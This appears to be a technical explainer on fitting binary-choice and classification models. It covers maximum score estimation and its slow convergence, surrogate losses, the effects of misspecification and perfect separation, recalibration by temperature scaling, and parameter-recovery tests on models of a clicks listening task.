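The method needs the right kind of data to find even the boundary. *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (Manski, 1985) completed the proof that the method converges. The proof requires at least one covariate that varies continuously over the whole number line. In the table above, x is only ever 0 or 1, so every boundary between 0 and 1 is right 73.1% of the time, and accuracy can't be used to choose among them. Maximum likelihood can still recover both coefficients from the same data.

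### The cube-root rate

Kim and Pollard worked out in 1990 how quickly the estimate converges, which Manski and Thompson had described as unknown in 1985. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1 over the cube root of the number of cases, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for maximum likelihood.

The reason is that few cases help locate the boundary, and their probabilities are close to 0.5. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and there are 1,000 cases. Moving the boundary from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the prediction for about 100 of them. Their true probabilities run from 0.50 to 0.55, so the correct boundary, 0.5, should classify about 52.5 of them correctly, and 0.6 about 47.5. Chance moves this 5-case lead by about 10 in either direction.

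Under 0/1 error, if a boundary is off by δ, the correct boundary's expected lead over it is proportional to nδ², while the chance variation in that lead is proportional to √(nδ). The expected lead is therefore larger than the chance variation only when δ is larger than about n^(−1/3). Under the log-likelihood, every case contributes a difference proportional to δ. The expected lead is again proportional to nδ², but the chance variation is proportional to √n × δ, so δ only has to be larger than about n^(−1/2).

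Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, measured both rates in simulations with two correlated, normally distributed covariates. They measured error as the angle between the estimated and true directions of the coefficients, over 10,000 repetitions. Going from 250 to 1,000 cases cut the typical error of logistic regression from 0.202 to 0.101 radians, almost exactly half. The error of maximum score estimation fell from 0.373 to 0.242, a ratio of 0.65, close to the 0.63 expected from the cube-root law. At the cube-root rate, maximum score estimation would need nearly 14,000 cases to match logistic regression with 1,000. However, the noise in the simulated data was logistic, so logistic regression had the advantage of a correct model.

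*Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) attributes the slow convergence to maximising a step function, and describes an alternative by Horowitz (1992) that replaces the step with a smooth curve. The smoothed estimator converges faster, but Liu and colleagues note, as Horowitz also found, that no estimator is guaranteed to reach the square-root rate without further assumptions. Part of the slowness therefore comes from assuming so little about u.

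The uncertainty of a maximum score estimate is also harder to measure. Error bars often come from the bootstrap, which refits the model to many random resamples of the data. According to *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011), the ordinary bootstrap can behave erratically for estimators that converge at a cube-root rate. Dependence between cases can simplify the problem. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) proves that the estimate can be normally distributed in large samples when cases share unobserved shocks along several groupings at once.

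### Searching for the most accurate boundary

Accuracy changes only when the boundary passes a case, so very small changes to a first guess don't show which way to move. Manski and Thompson observed that searching along any one direction is still easy, because the program only has to calculate where the boundary crosses each case and check the accuracy in each interval between those points. Their program searched along a set of perpendicular directions, then along random ones, and stopped when it found no improvement. With an intercept and one covariate, one such search finds the maximum. With more covariates, the program might stop without finding it.

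The reason is the number of ways a boundary can divide the cases. With one covariate, it can divide 1,000 cases in only 2,000 ways, but with five covariates, and no special alignment among the cases, there are about 16.5 trillion. Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming*, describe the exact problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable in the worst case as the problem grows. Integer-programming software can solve problems of moderate size, but according to Horowitz and Lee, most published applications have gone no further than around 1,000 cases.

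Horowitz and Lee avoid the search by solving an easier problem. They assume that the covariates take a limited number of values, so that many cases share each combination. For each combination, they check whether the event's frequency is clearly above or below a chosen threshold, such as one half. If it is, a + bx must have the matching sign there, which restricts the coefficients. For a new case, they then compute the lowest and highest values of a + bx that these restrictions allow. Each computation is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even when it is large.

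In the example with x equal to 0 or 1, we can set the coefficient on x to 1 and call the intercept c. The event has probability 0.269 at x = 0, so c can't be positive. It has probability 0.731 at x = 1, so 1 + c can't be negative. So c lies between −1 and 0. For a new case with x = 1.3, the sum 1.3 + c is between 0.3 and 1.3, and the answer is yes. For x = 0.4, the sum is between −0.6 and 0.4, so the answer could be yes or no. Horowitz and Lee prove that abstaining then has the smallest worst-case regret, provided that the loss from abstaining is small enough compared with the loss from a mistake. If abstaining isn't possible, the best rule picks yes or no at random, with odds that depend on the losses from the two errors. Logistic regression would give a probability of 0.45 at x = 0.4, but only by relying on the logistic shape between the two observed points.

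Horowitz and Lee tried the method on 2,880 employer ratings of résumés, grouped into 12 combinations of grade average and whether the candidate had held a prestigious internship. The outcome was a hiring interest of at least 5 out of 10. Logistic regression classified six combinations as yes and six as no. The new method, after allowing for sampling error, classified four as yes and four as no, and left four undecided. In a simulation modelled on these data, they classified a candidate with a combination that didn't occur in the sample. With 2,880 cases, the estimated rule differed from the rule based on the true probabilities 51% of the time. With three times as many cases, this fell to 1.5%. The method scales well (their second application has more than two million observations), but it needs a lot of data to give a definite classification.

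### Surrogate losses

Machine learning researchers have mostly chosen instead to minimise a smoother loss and hope that this also gives high accuracy. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when this is justified.

The model produces a score f, such as the log odds, and predicts yes when f is positive. The margin m is f if the event happened and −f if it didn't, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The 0/1 loss drops from 1 to 0 at m = 0. The log loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The hinge loss, which the support vector machine (a widely used classifier) minimises along with a penalty on large coefficients, is 1 − m for margins below 1 and zero above that. The log and hinge losses are both convex, and convex losses used in place of the 0/1 loss are called surrogates.

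Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every true probability other than one half, any score with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best score. (This sense of "calibrated" is unrelated to the calibration of forecasts.) A convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it has a single, negative slope at margin m = 0. The log loss has slope −1/2 there and the hinge loss has slope −1, so both meet the condition. A loss that equals e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones does not, because it has a kink at zero. When the true probability is between one third and one half, the best score under that loss is 0, although it should be negative.

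For the log loss, one can see the result directly. The best forecast at each x is the true probability, and a threshold at one half then gives the best possible prediction. Bartlett and colleagues also cover forecasts that are only nearly right. If p is 0.7 and the forecast is on the wrong side of one half, the error rate for that case is 0.7 instead of 0.3, an excess of 0.4. The excess log loss is then at least that of a forecast of 0.5, which is 0.082. A classifier therefore can't lose much accuracy without also losing log loss. Their general bound implies that

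excess error rate ≤ √(2 × excess log loss).

A model whose expected log loss is within 0.0002 of the lowest possible value has an accuracy within 2 percentage points of the best possible. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* extends such bounds to proper scores in general and to classification error that weights false positives and false negatives differently.

"Lowest possible" here means lowest among all functions of x. The argument works separately at each x, so the class of models must include one that comes close to the true probability at every x. A model with log odds linear in x meets this condition if the true log odds are also linear in x. Otherwise, the bound may be of little use.

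The hinge loss has an even tighter bound, because the excess error rate is never more than the excess hinge loss. But it gives no probabilities. For scores between −1 and 1, its expected value is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + f) = 1 − f(2p − 1).

This is twice the expected sampled 0/1 loss of the forecast q = (1 + f)/2, so it has the same flaw. The best score is 1 whenever p is above one half and −1 whenever it is below. In *Comment*, a response to an article on support vector machines, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) conclude that with enough data the output of a flexible support vector machine shows only which side of one half each probability is on.

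### Logistic regression with errors that aren't logistic

The main argument for maximum score estimation is that nobody knows the distribution of u. But under some conditions, logistic regression gets the relative sizes of the slopes right even when that distribution isn't logistic. Ruud gave such conditions in 1983, but he assumed without proof that the fitted slopes are a positive multiple of the true ones. A multiple of zero would have meant no effect, and a negative one would have reversed the signs. Chang and colleagues supply the proof.

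They keep Manski's assumption that the median of u is zero, along with the technical conditions on the likelihood, and add two requirements. The distribution of u may depend on the covariates only through the weighted sum that determines the choice. And the average of each covariate, among cases with the same weighted sum, must be a linear function of that sum. The fitted slopes then converge to c times the true slopes for some positive c. If one covariate matters three times as much as another, the fitted coefficients will show that ratio, although the fitted probabilities may be wrong. (With a single covariate, the result guarantees only the sign of the slope.)

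The requirement on the covariates is the demanding one. It holds when they jointly follow a normal distribution or any other elliptical distribution, meaning one whose contours of equal density are ellipses. Age and age squared don't have such a distribution, and neither does a set of yes/no indicators. An elliptical distribution is sufficient but not necessary, and Chang and colleagues mention that weighting the observations can bring other data closer to the condition. Liu and colleagues rely on the same kind of requirement to get square-root convergence without assuming logistic errors. The faster rate therefore depends on an assumption about the covariates, which an analyst can at least inspect, whereas the errors are never observed.

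The intercept, however, converges to c times its true value plus a shift that need not be zero, so the fitted boundary can have the right orientation but the wrong position. To correct this, Chang, Park and Yan (2026), in *Using SVM to Estimate and Predict Binary Choice Models*, suggest estimating the slopes with a convex loss, holding them fixed, and choosing the intercept by maximum score. This leaves only the intercept to search for, which takes a single pass through the sorted cases. They prove that support vector machines also recover the slope direction under these conditions. But if one outcome is much rarer than the other, the machine may predict the common outcome for every case unless the analyst gives the rare cases more weight.

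## Fitting when the model is wrong or can memorise the data

Maximum likelihood recovers the true probabilities when the model can reproduce them and there are enough data to estimate its parameters. If the model is misspecified, the fit is a compromise that may classify worse than the same model with other parameter values. Fitted probabilities go to 0 or 1 when the model can memorise the outcomes, even under the log loss.

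### The closest wrong model

As with a single probability, the expected log loss is the entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and only the divergence depends on the model's parameters. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore picks the parameter value with the smallest average divergence from the truth. This minimum is zero when the model is correct and positive when it is misspecified. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that collecting more data generally doesn't help with misspecification.

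The closest model in this sense need not put the most forecasts on the right side of one half. Suppose 80% of cases have x = 1 and a true probability of 0.7, and the other 20% have x = 5 and a true probability of 0.1. The model is a logistic curve with no intercept, q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−bx)). Its two fitted probabilities are both above one half if b is positive and both below if b is negative, so it can't give the best answers, which are yes at x = 1 and no at x = 5. The expected log loss is lowest where

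0.8 × (q(1) − 0.7) + 0.2 × 5 × (q(5) − 0.1) = 0,

which gives b ≈ −0.17. The model then predicts no for everybody and is right 42% of the time. Any positive b predicts yes for everybody and is right 58% of the time.

| | Truth | Best b for log loss (−0.174) | Best b for Brier score (−0.152) | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at x = 1 | 0.7 | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.525 |
| Probability at x = 5 | 0.1 | 0.295 | 0.318 | 0.622 |
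| Expected log loss | 0.5537 | 0.6728 | 0.6731 | 0.7243 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.1860 | 0.2410 | 0.2408 | 0.2651 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 42% | 42% | 58% |

The minority at x = 5 outweighs the majority at x = 1 because a change in b moves its log odds five times as far. At b = 0, where both forecasts are one half, the cases at x = 1 contribute 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the slope of the average log-likelihood, and the cases at x = 5 contribute −0.2 × 5 × 0.4 = −0.40. The total is negative, so the fitted b is negative. Accuracy gives every case the same weight, whatever its x.

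The higher accuracy comes with worse probabilities. Every positive b has the same accuracy, including b = 10, which makes the event almost certain at x = 5, where it happens one time in ten. A positive b is the better choice for someone who needs only a yes or no and minds both errors equally, but its output is not reliable as a probability. Gradient descent can also fail to find a positive b. The sampled 0/1 loss falls towards 0.42 as b grows, but descent from b = 0 ends up in a shallower minimum of 0.47 near b = −0.42.

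Adding an intercept removes the conflict. With two parameters, the model can match both probabilities exactly. Maximum likelihood gives log odds of 1.61 − 0.76x, which cross zero at x = 2.1, and accuracy rises to 74%, the best possible.

The conflict can arise even when the model contains the best classifier, unlike the model without an intercept here. Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, prove this for linear scores fitted with a convex loss, such as the log loss. They construct populations in which some linear score classifies as well as any function could, but the coefficients with the lowest expected loss can be almost perpendicular to that score's coefficients. This is a worst case, and the covariates matter a great deal. In simulations in *Classification as Direction Recovery* (2022), misspecified models fitted to uncorrelated covariates came to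 classify as well as possible as the data grew, although their probabilities stayed wrong. With correlated covariates, neither the classifications nor the probabilities reached the optimum.

Cheng and Duchi's remedy, for data in which several people label each case, is to fit the model to the majority vote on each case. If each label is a yes with probability 0.7, the majority vote is a yes with probability 0.84 for five labels and 0.98 for 25. As the number of labels per case grows, the fitted classifier approaches the best one, provided the model contains it. This allows the analyst to fit a classifier with a smooth loss, but it gives up the probabilities, because the majority votes no longer show that the original probability was 0.7.

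### Fitting for the decision

Lenders often approve or reject applicants by applying a fixed cutoff to a maximum likelihood estimate of the default probability. Lieli and White examine this practice in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*. Lenders account for the cost of each error when they set the cutoff, but not when they estimate the probability. In *Predicting Binary Outcomes* (a 2010 working paper, published in a journal in 2013), Elliott and Lieli also use these costs to fit the model.

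Their decision maker acts when the probability is above a threshold c. The maximum utility estimator chooses the parameters whose decisions would have given the highest total utility on past data, where a correct decision to act has utility 1 − c and a correct decision not to act has utility c. Both c and the importance of a case may vary with the covariates. When c is one half and all cases are equally important, this is maximum score estimation.

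The model then only has to be on the correct side of the threshold. If the true probability crosses the threshold three times as x increases, a cubic in x can reproduce the best decisions, whatever the curve's shape between the crossings. The criterion is a step function, so Elliott and Lieli maximise it by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse value to escape a poor local maximum.

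They compared the estimator with logistic regression in two simulations. In the first, x was uniform between −2.5 and 2.5 and the true log odds were −0.5x + 0.2x³. Each of 500 repetitions used 75 cases for fitting and 5,000 new ones for evaluation. A linear model was misspecified, but a standard test at the 5% level detected this only about a third of the time. The second simulation had two covariates, 500 cases for fitting and a probability curve so irregular that no logistic regression with polynomial terms could reproduce it.

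The results below are percentages of the utility that someone who knew the true probabilities would earn on new cases. Never acting counts as zero.

| Simulation and threshold | Terms | Logistic regression | Maximum utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.5 | Linear | 37.0 | 50.3 |
| First, 0.5 | Cubic | 73.1 | 67.1 |
| First, 0.5 + 0.025x | Linear | 11.6 | 31.9 |
| First, 0.5 + 0.025x | Cubic | 67.1 | 61.3 |
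| Second, 0.75 | Linear | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Second, 0.75 | Cubic | 60.1 | 81.4 |
| Second, 0.75, central cases count triple | Linear | 30.2 | 57.4 |
| Second, 0.75, central cases count triple | Cubic | 34.2 | 71.9 |

Logistic regression won only in the first simulation, when it included cubic terms and was therefore correctly specified, and it led by about 6 points. When it was misspecified, it lost by 11 to 38 points.

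These gains look large partly because little utility was available. In the first simulation, even the true probabilities classify only about 59% of cases correctly at a threshold of one half. With the sloping threshold, the linear maximum utility model achieved almost three times the utility of linear logistic regression, but its accuracy was 54% against 53%. The correct cubic logistic regression beat both, at 57%. The first simulation therefore supports adding the cubic term more than changing the estimator. The second simulation does support changing the estimator, since no polynomial would have made logistic regression work well.

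The estimator is also more prone to overfitting than logistic regression. With cubic terms and a threshold of one half, its utility on the 75 cases used for fitting was 226% of that achieved with the true probabilities, compared with 139% for logistic regression. Figures above 100% are possible because a fitted model can fit chance patterns in its own sample. On new cases, the figures fell to 67% for the estimator and 73% for logistic regression.

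### Disagreement among proper scores

Different strictly proper scores can lead to different parameters. In the no-intercept example, minimising the Brier score gives b ≈ −0.15, while minimising the log loss gives b ≈ −0.17. The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to the log odds is q − p. For the Brier score it is 2q(1 − q)(q − p), and the extra factor 2q(1 − q) shrinks as the forecast moves away from one half. The forecast is further from one half at x = 5 than at x = 1, so the x = 5 cases have less influence on the Brier fit and b stays closer to zero.

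The difference between the fits is small, but it can change a decision. At x = 5, the Brier fit gives 31.8% and the log loss fit gives 29.5%, so someone who acts at 30% or above would act only if they used the Brier fit. The true probability is 10%, so the log loss fit leads to the right decision. At x = 1, the Brier fit gives 46.2% and the log loss fit gives 45.7%, so someone who acts at 46% or above would again act only if they used the Brier fit. The true probability there is 70%, so the Brier fit leads to the right decision.

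In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (2015; journal version 2016), Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger measured how far such fits can differ. They fitted a logistic curve with one coefficient and no intercept to a million simulated cases from each of four populations, using six strictly proper scores. One was the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The fitted coefficients for three of the scores were as follows.

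| True log odds | Range of x | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| −0.5x + 0.2x² | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −1 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| √x | 0 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The scores agree in the first population because it is symmetric: x is spread evenly around zero, and the true probability at −x is one minus the probability at x. Elliott and colleagues derive a condition for two of their scores to agree in such a population. The model's overestimates and underestimates must balance on each side of zero. They consider the symmetry unlikely in practice. In the second population the true curve isn't symmetric, and two scores that treat low and high probabilities differently gave −0.33 and −0.64 instead of −0.44.

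In the last population, someone who acts when the probability is above 0.9 should act when x is above 4.8. The log loss fit puts this cutoff at 5.1 and the Brier fit puts it at 3.9, so they lead to the wrong decision in about 3% and 10% of cases respectively. For someone who acts when the probability is above 0.7, the correct cutoff is x = 0.7, but the log loss fit puts it at 2.0 and the Brier fit at 1.5. The Brier fit now does better, with an error rate of about 8% compared with 13% for the log loss fit. In their comparisons for the last two populations, Elliott and colleagues found that replacing the log loss with another symmetric score changed up to 15% and 17.5% of decisions respectively. Each score emphasises different thresholds, so the choice of score affects which users get better decisions.

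Fitting with the score that will later be used to judge the forecasts is optimal by construction with unlimited data, but with a small sample maximum likelihood can be the better choice. With 120 cases for each fit, fitting with the judging score beat maximum likelihood in more than half of the repetitions in 13 of 20 combinations of population and score. For the Brier score, it did better in 75% of the repetitions in the third population but only 47% in the fourth, even though the two fits have very different targets in the fourth. The Brier estimates there were much noisier, with the middle 80% spanning 0.83, compared with 0.23 for maximum likelihood.

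### How far a richer model helps

All of these conflicts arise because the model can't reproduce the true probabilities, so the obvious remedy is to improve the model. Adding an intercept is enough in the first example. In the population with log odds of √x, using √x as the covariate instead of x would make all six scores agree. A better model improves the probabilities for every user, so it is usually worth trying before a special fitting criterion.

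But more flexible models have drawbacks. Jewson accepts that a better specified model would remove many of the problems, but warns against losing the structure and interpretability of a simple model, and adds that even very complex models can be misspecified. Horowitz and Lee note that methods which assume nothing about the shape of the probability curve extrapolate poorly. If the covariates are discrete, these methods can't classify a combination that is missing from the sample, and they are imprecise for rare combinations.

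Elliott and Lieli also tested a method of this kind, which estimates each probability from nearby cases. In their first simulation, with 75 cases and a threshold of one half, it achieved 49% of the available utility, well below the correct logistic regression's 73%. In the second, with 500 cases, it achieved 75%, more than any logistic regression but less than the cubic maximum utility model's 81%. So the special criterion is easiest to justify when the data are too few for a flexible model, the analyst can't find the right terms, and the losses from the errors are known.

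Averaging several simple models is a simpler way to add flexibility. In the no-intercept example, averaging the curves with b = 10 and b = −0.5, with weights 0.3 and 0.7, gives forecasts of 0.56 at x = 1 and 0.35 at x = 5. No single curve can produce both forecasts. The average classifies both groups correctly, and its expected log loss is 0.619, compared with 0.673 for the best single curve.

Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021), in *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, study an algorithm that averages all the curves in a family, weighting each by how well it has forecast so far. Even under slight misspecification, a method that must forecast with a single logistic curve can, in the worst case, have an excess loss over the best such curve that shrinks only like 1/√n until n is enormous. The excess loss of the averaged forecast shrinks roughly like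 (log n)/n. Averaging therefore helps when data are limited, but it doesn't correct the model. As data accumulate, the weights concentrate on the best single curve, so in the example the forecasts would return to those of b ≈ −0.17. To keep the gain from averaging, the analyst has to fit the weights as parameters.

### Perfect separation

Minimising the log loss can also produce extreme probabilities when the model is correct. Suppose there are four cases, with no event at x = −2 and x = −1 and an event at x = 1 and x = 2. For the curve with no intercept, the average log loss is 0.22 at b = 1, 0.0034 at b = 5 and 0.00002 at b = 10. It keeps falling as b increases, so no finite b minimises it. If the true b is 1, this pattern of outcomes has a 41% chance.

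Statisticians call such data separated. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that a logistic regression has an infinite maximum likelihood estimate exactly when some weighted sum of the covariates separates the events from the non-events, as Kosmidis and Firth (2018) recount in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*. This holds even if some events and non-events tie on the boundary. For example, if everyone in one group has the event and the other group is mixed, the coefficient for the group is infinite.

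Software can fail to warn of the problem. Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of basketball teams from 262 games at the start of the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. The standard routine in the statistical language R gave no warning and reported a strength of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97. The likelihood is maximised at minus infinity, and −19.24 is where the routine stopped. A reader who divides the estimate by its standard error gets −0.02 and might conclude that there is no evidence of a difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

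Separation can occur even in large samples, because a rare covariate can separate the few cases it applies to. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a regression on about 5.5 million observations and 37 covariates. An analyst can check for separation before fitting by solving a linear program.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large coefficients. In the four-case example, adding 0.1b² to the total log loss gives a finite estimate of about 1.85. Firth's method uses a different penalty, which grows without limit as the coefficients go to infinity. For a single probability, this is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to the data. With 17 losses in 17 games, the estimated probability of winning is then 0.5/18, or about 0.03, instead of 0. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the method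 always gives finite estimates for logistic regression, as long as no covariate is an exact linear combination of the others.

The strength of a squared penalty has to be chosen, and the usual methods can fail when the data are separated. *On resampling methods for model assessment in penalized and unpenalized logistic regression* (2021) warns that cross-validation and a common information criterion will then often set the strength to zero, which makes the estimates infinite again. Cross-validation scores each penalty strength on cases left out of the fit, and if those cases also fall on the correct side of the boundary, the steepest curve gets the best score.

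### Memorising the outcomes

A model with enough parameters can separate almost any data. At the extreme, it can fit a different probability to each training case. Each case has only one outcome, so the log loss is lowest when the fitted probability is 1 for events that happened and 0 for those that didn't. The log loss is strictly proper, but that doesn't prevent memorisation, because propriety concerns expected loss, while a memorising model minimises the loss on outcomes that have already happened.

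Suppose 1,000 people each have a 70% chance of an event, and it happens to 700 of them. A model that memorises the outcomes assigns a probability of 1 to those 700 and 0 to the other 300. Its training log loss is zero and its training accuracy is 100%. If the same people face the event again, its forecasts match the new outcomes only 58% of the time on average. Its expected Brier score is 0.42, twice that of forecasting 0.7 for everyone, and its expected log loss is infinite. If training stopped when the forecasts reached 0.99 and 0.01, the expected log loss would still be 1.94, compared with 0.61 for forecasting 0.7 for everyone.

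Neural networks can come close to memorising the data when training passes over it many times. In 2017 Guo and colleagues observed that the deep networks of the time were badly calibrated and often overconfident, and that during training they began to overfit on log loss before they did on accuracy. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident in the same answers.

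Neural networks can no longer be assumed to be overconfident. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work that found good calibration in many models trained in a single pass over a very large data set. A single pass leaves little room for memorisation because the model trains on each case only once. Miscalibration remains common when training makes several passes, as is usual for smaller data sets and for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task.

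Some recent image classifiers are instead underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their probabilities imply. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three newer designs, which it compared with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It measured expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The newer ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

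Overconfidence also has causes other than memorisation. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a mathematical result that having too many parameters doesn't fully explain it. Ordinary logistic regression shows the same tendency on a small scale. Kosmidis and Firth note that, even without separation, maximum likelihood estimates are typically larger in absolute value than estimates corrected for bias. Larger coefficients make the predicted probabilities more extreme.

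### Held-out data and recalibration

Held-out cases reveal memorisation because the model hasn't seen their outcomes. Early stopping, a common precaution, keeps the version of the model with the lowest held-out loss. Berta and colleagues show that when this loss is the log loss, its expected value is the sum of a calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the forecast probabilities would remove, and a refinement error, which would remain.

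In the no-intercept example, the fitted forecasts of 0.457 and 0.295 have a total loss of 0.673. The misspecified model still gives the two groups different forecasts, and only the values are wrong. Relabelling them as 0.7 and 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.554, so the calibration error is 0.119 and the refinement error is 0.554.

Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error reached their minima at different times during the training of an image classifier, so stopping at the lowest total loss was too early for one and too late for the other. They recommend stopping when the estimated refinement error is lowest and then removing the calibration error. This gave a lower loss on new data across several kinds of model and data.

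That second step is recalibration. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the log odds by one number T, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out data. If a model gives its answers a probability of 0.99 but is right 80% of the time, T = 3.3 turns the 0.99 into 0.80. The data must be held out because, on training cases that the model already classifies perfectly, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, which makes the forecasts more extreme.

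Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a positive number, which never changes their sign, so accuracy at a threshold of one half stays the same. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested it on language models used as content moderators, all of which were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at 9.0 a stated probability of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and did not change the rates of false alarms and misses.

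Temperature scaling can't repair the no-intercept example, because dividing the log odds by T only replaces b with b/T, and maximum likelihood has already found the best b. A method that also shifts the log odds would work. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing function from old forecasts to new ones, would also work, because the group with the lower forecast has the lower true probability. Either would raise the accuracy from 42% to 74%. Isotonic regression is more flexible but needs more held-out data.

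Recalibration also assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary photographs. But for EVA, another of the newer models, it raised the error by 0.018 on images with the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 on those with the highest, compared with no recalibration. Temperature scaling had made EVA's forecasts more extreme to correct for underconfidence, and the model was less accurate on the corrupted images.

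## Testing whether a fit recovers known parameters

Held-out data can show whether a model forecasts well, but not whether its parameters are right. *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* compares two ways of fitting the same models to ten data sets of human and animal choices. The two methods predicted about equally well but gave different parameter values. The difference matters because psychologists interpret the parameters as facts about a person, such as how quickly they learn. Nobody knows the true values for a real person, so researchers test their fitting methods on simulated people whose values they chose.

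### Running a recovery test

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give a recipe for this test, which they call parameter recovery. Extended to compare fitting criteria, it has five steps:

1. Choose parameter values, ideally across the range found in fits to real data.
2. Simulate the experiment with those values, using the planned number of trials.
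3. Fit the model to the simulated choices, once by each criterion.
4. Repeat with new parameter values and new random choices.
5. Compare the fitted values with the true ones.

The number of simulations varies between papers. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* used 200 simulated people, each with different parameters. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* used 100 parameter combinations per model and simulated each one 100 times, which separates the effect of the parameter values from chance.

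Most researchers summarise the comparison by the correlation between true and fitted values. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025) say in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models* that there is no agreed minimum for this correlation. They mention a proposed standard of 0.7 but accept 0.5, because most parameters of one of their models were below 0.7 even with clean data.

A fit can also be useless even when its values correlate highly with the true ones. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits each one by minimizing the sampled 0/1 loss with unlimited data. Every fitted value is then 0 or 1, yet the correlation with the truth is 0.87. Wilson and Collins recommend plotting fitted values against true ones, which would reveal this problem. They also recommend checking whether the fitted parameters correlate with each other when the true ones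 don't, because such a correlation means that one parameter can compensate for another.

When recovery fails, Wilson and Collins suspect a bug in the code or an experiment that provides too little information. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* distinguishes two causes by repeating the test without noise. Some parameters were then recovered more accurately, so noise had been the main problem for them. Others were still recovered poorly, which suggested that the model had more parameters than the task could determine. Another possible cause is a fitting criterion that targets the wrong quantity, which produces an error that remains however many trials the analyst simulates.

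### The clicks task and its models

Radillo and colleagues ran recovery tests on models of a listening task that other researchers had given to rats. The listener hears clicks in both ears, at a higher average rate on one side, and the rates swap sides at unpredictable times. When the sound stops, the listener has to indicate which side had the higher rate at the end. In the simulations described here, the rates were 20 and 5 clicks per second, they swapped sides once per second on average, and each trial lasted two seconds.

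An ideal listener keeps a running total y, the log odds that the right side is currently faster. Each click on the right adds ln(20/5), or about 1.39, and each click on the left subtracts the same amount. Old clicks become less relevant because the sides may have swapped since, so between clicks the total shrinks towards zero at a speed of

2h × sinh(y), where sinh(y) = (e^y − e^(−y))/2.

Here h is the number of swaps per second that the listener assumes. This is the nonlinear model. The linear model replaces the expression with γy. In both, the answer is "right" if y is positive at the end.

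The discounting parameter, h in the nonlinear model and γ in the linear one, sets how quickly the listener discards old evidence. With these click rates, the linear model is most accurate at γ ≈ 6.75, where a click loses half its weight in a tenth of a second. It is then almost as accurate as the ideal listener, although it discards evidence differently. When a single click has moved the total from zero, the nonlinear model with h = 1 loses evidence at 3.75 units per second and the linear model at 9.4. After three rapid clicks on the same side, the rates are 64 and 28. Because the nonlinear model discards strong evidence so fast, its accuracy depends less on the exact value of h, and h is harder to estimate from its choices.

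So far, the model always gives the same answer to the same clicks. To model a less reliable listener, Radillo and colleagues added sensory noise, making the evidence from each click a normally distributed random number with mean 1.39 and standard deviation σ. At σ = 2, their highest noise level, 24% of clicks on the right count as evidence for the left. In the linear model, the final total for a given series of clicks is also normally distributed. If its mean is E and its variance is V, the model answers "right" with probability Φ(E/√V), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

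### Recovery by maximum likelihood

Radillo and colleagues generated choices from each model, with h = 1 in one and γ ≈ 6.75 in the other, and then fitted both models to both sets of choices. For each of the four pairs of generating and fitted models, they ran 500 fits at each of five sample sizes, from 100 to 500 trials. The fitting procedure was given everything except the discounting parameter, including the noise level. These are the results for 500 trials.

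| Model that made the choices | Fitted model | Position of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 50.4% above the true value |
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | 44.2% below the true value |
| Nonlinear | Linear | 98% above the reference value |
| Linear | Nonlinear | 86.6% below the reference value |

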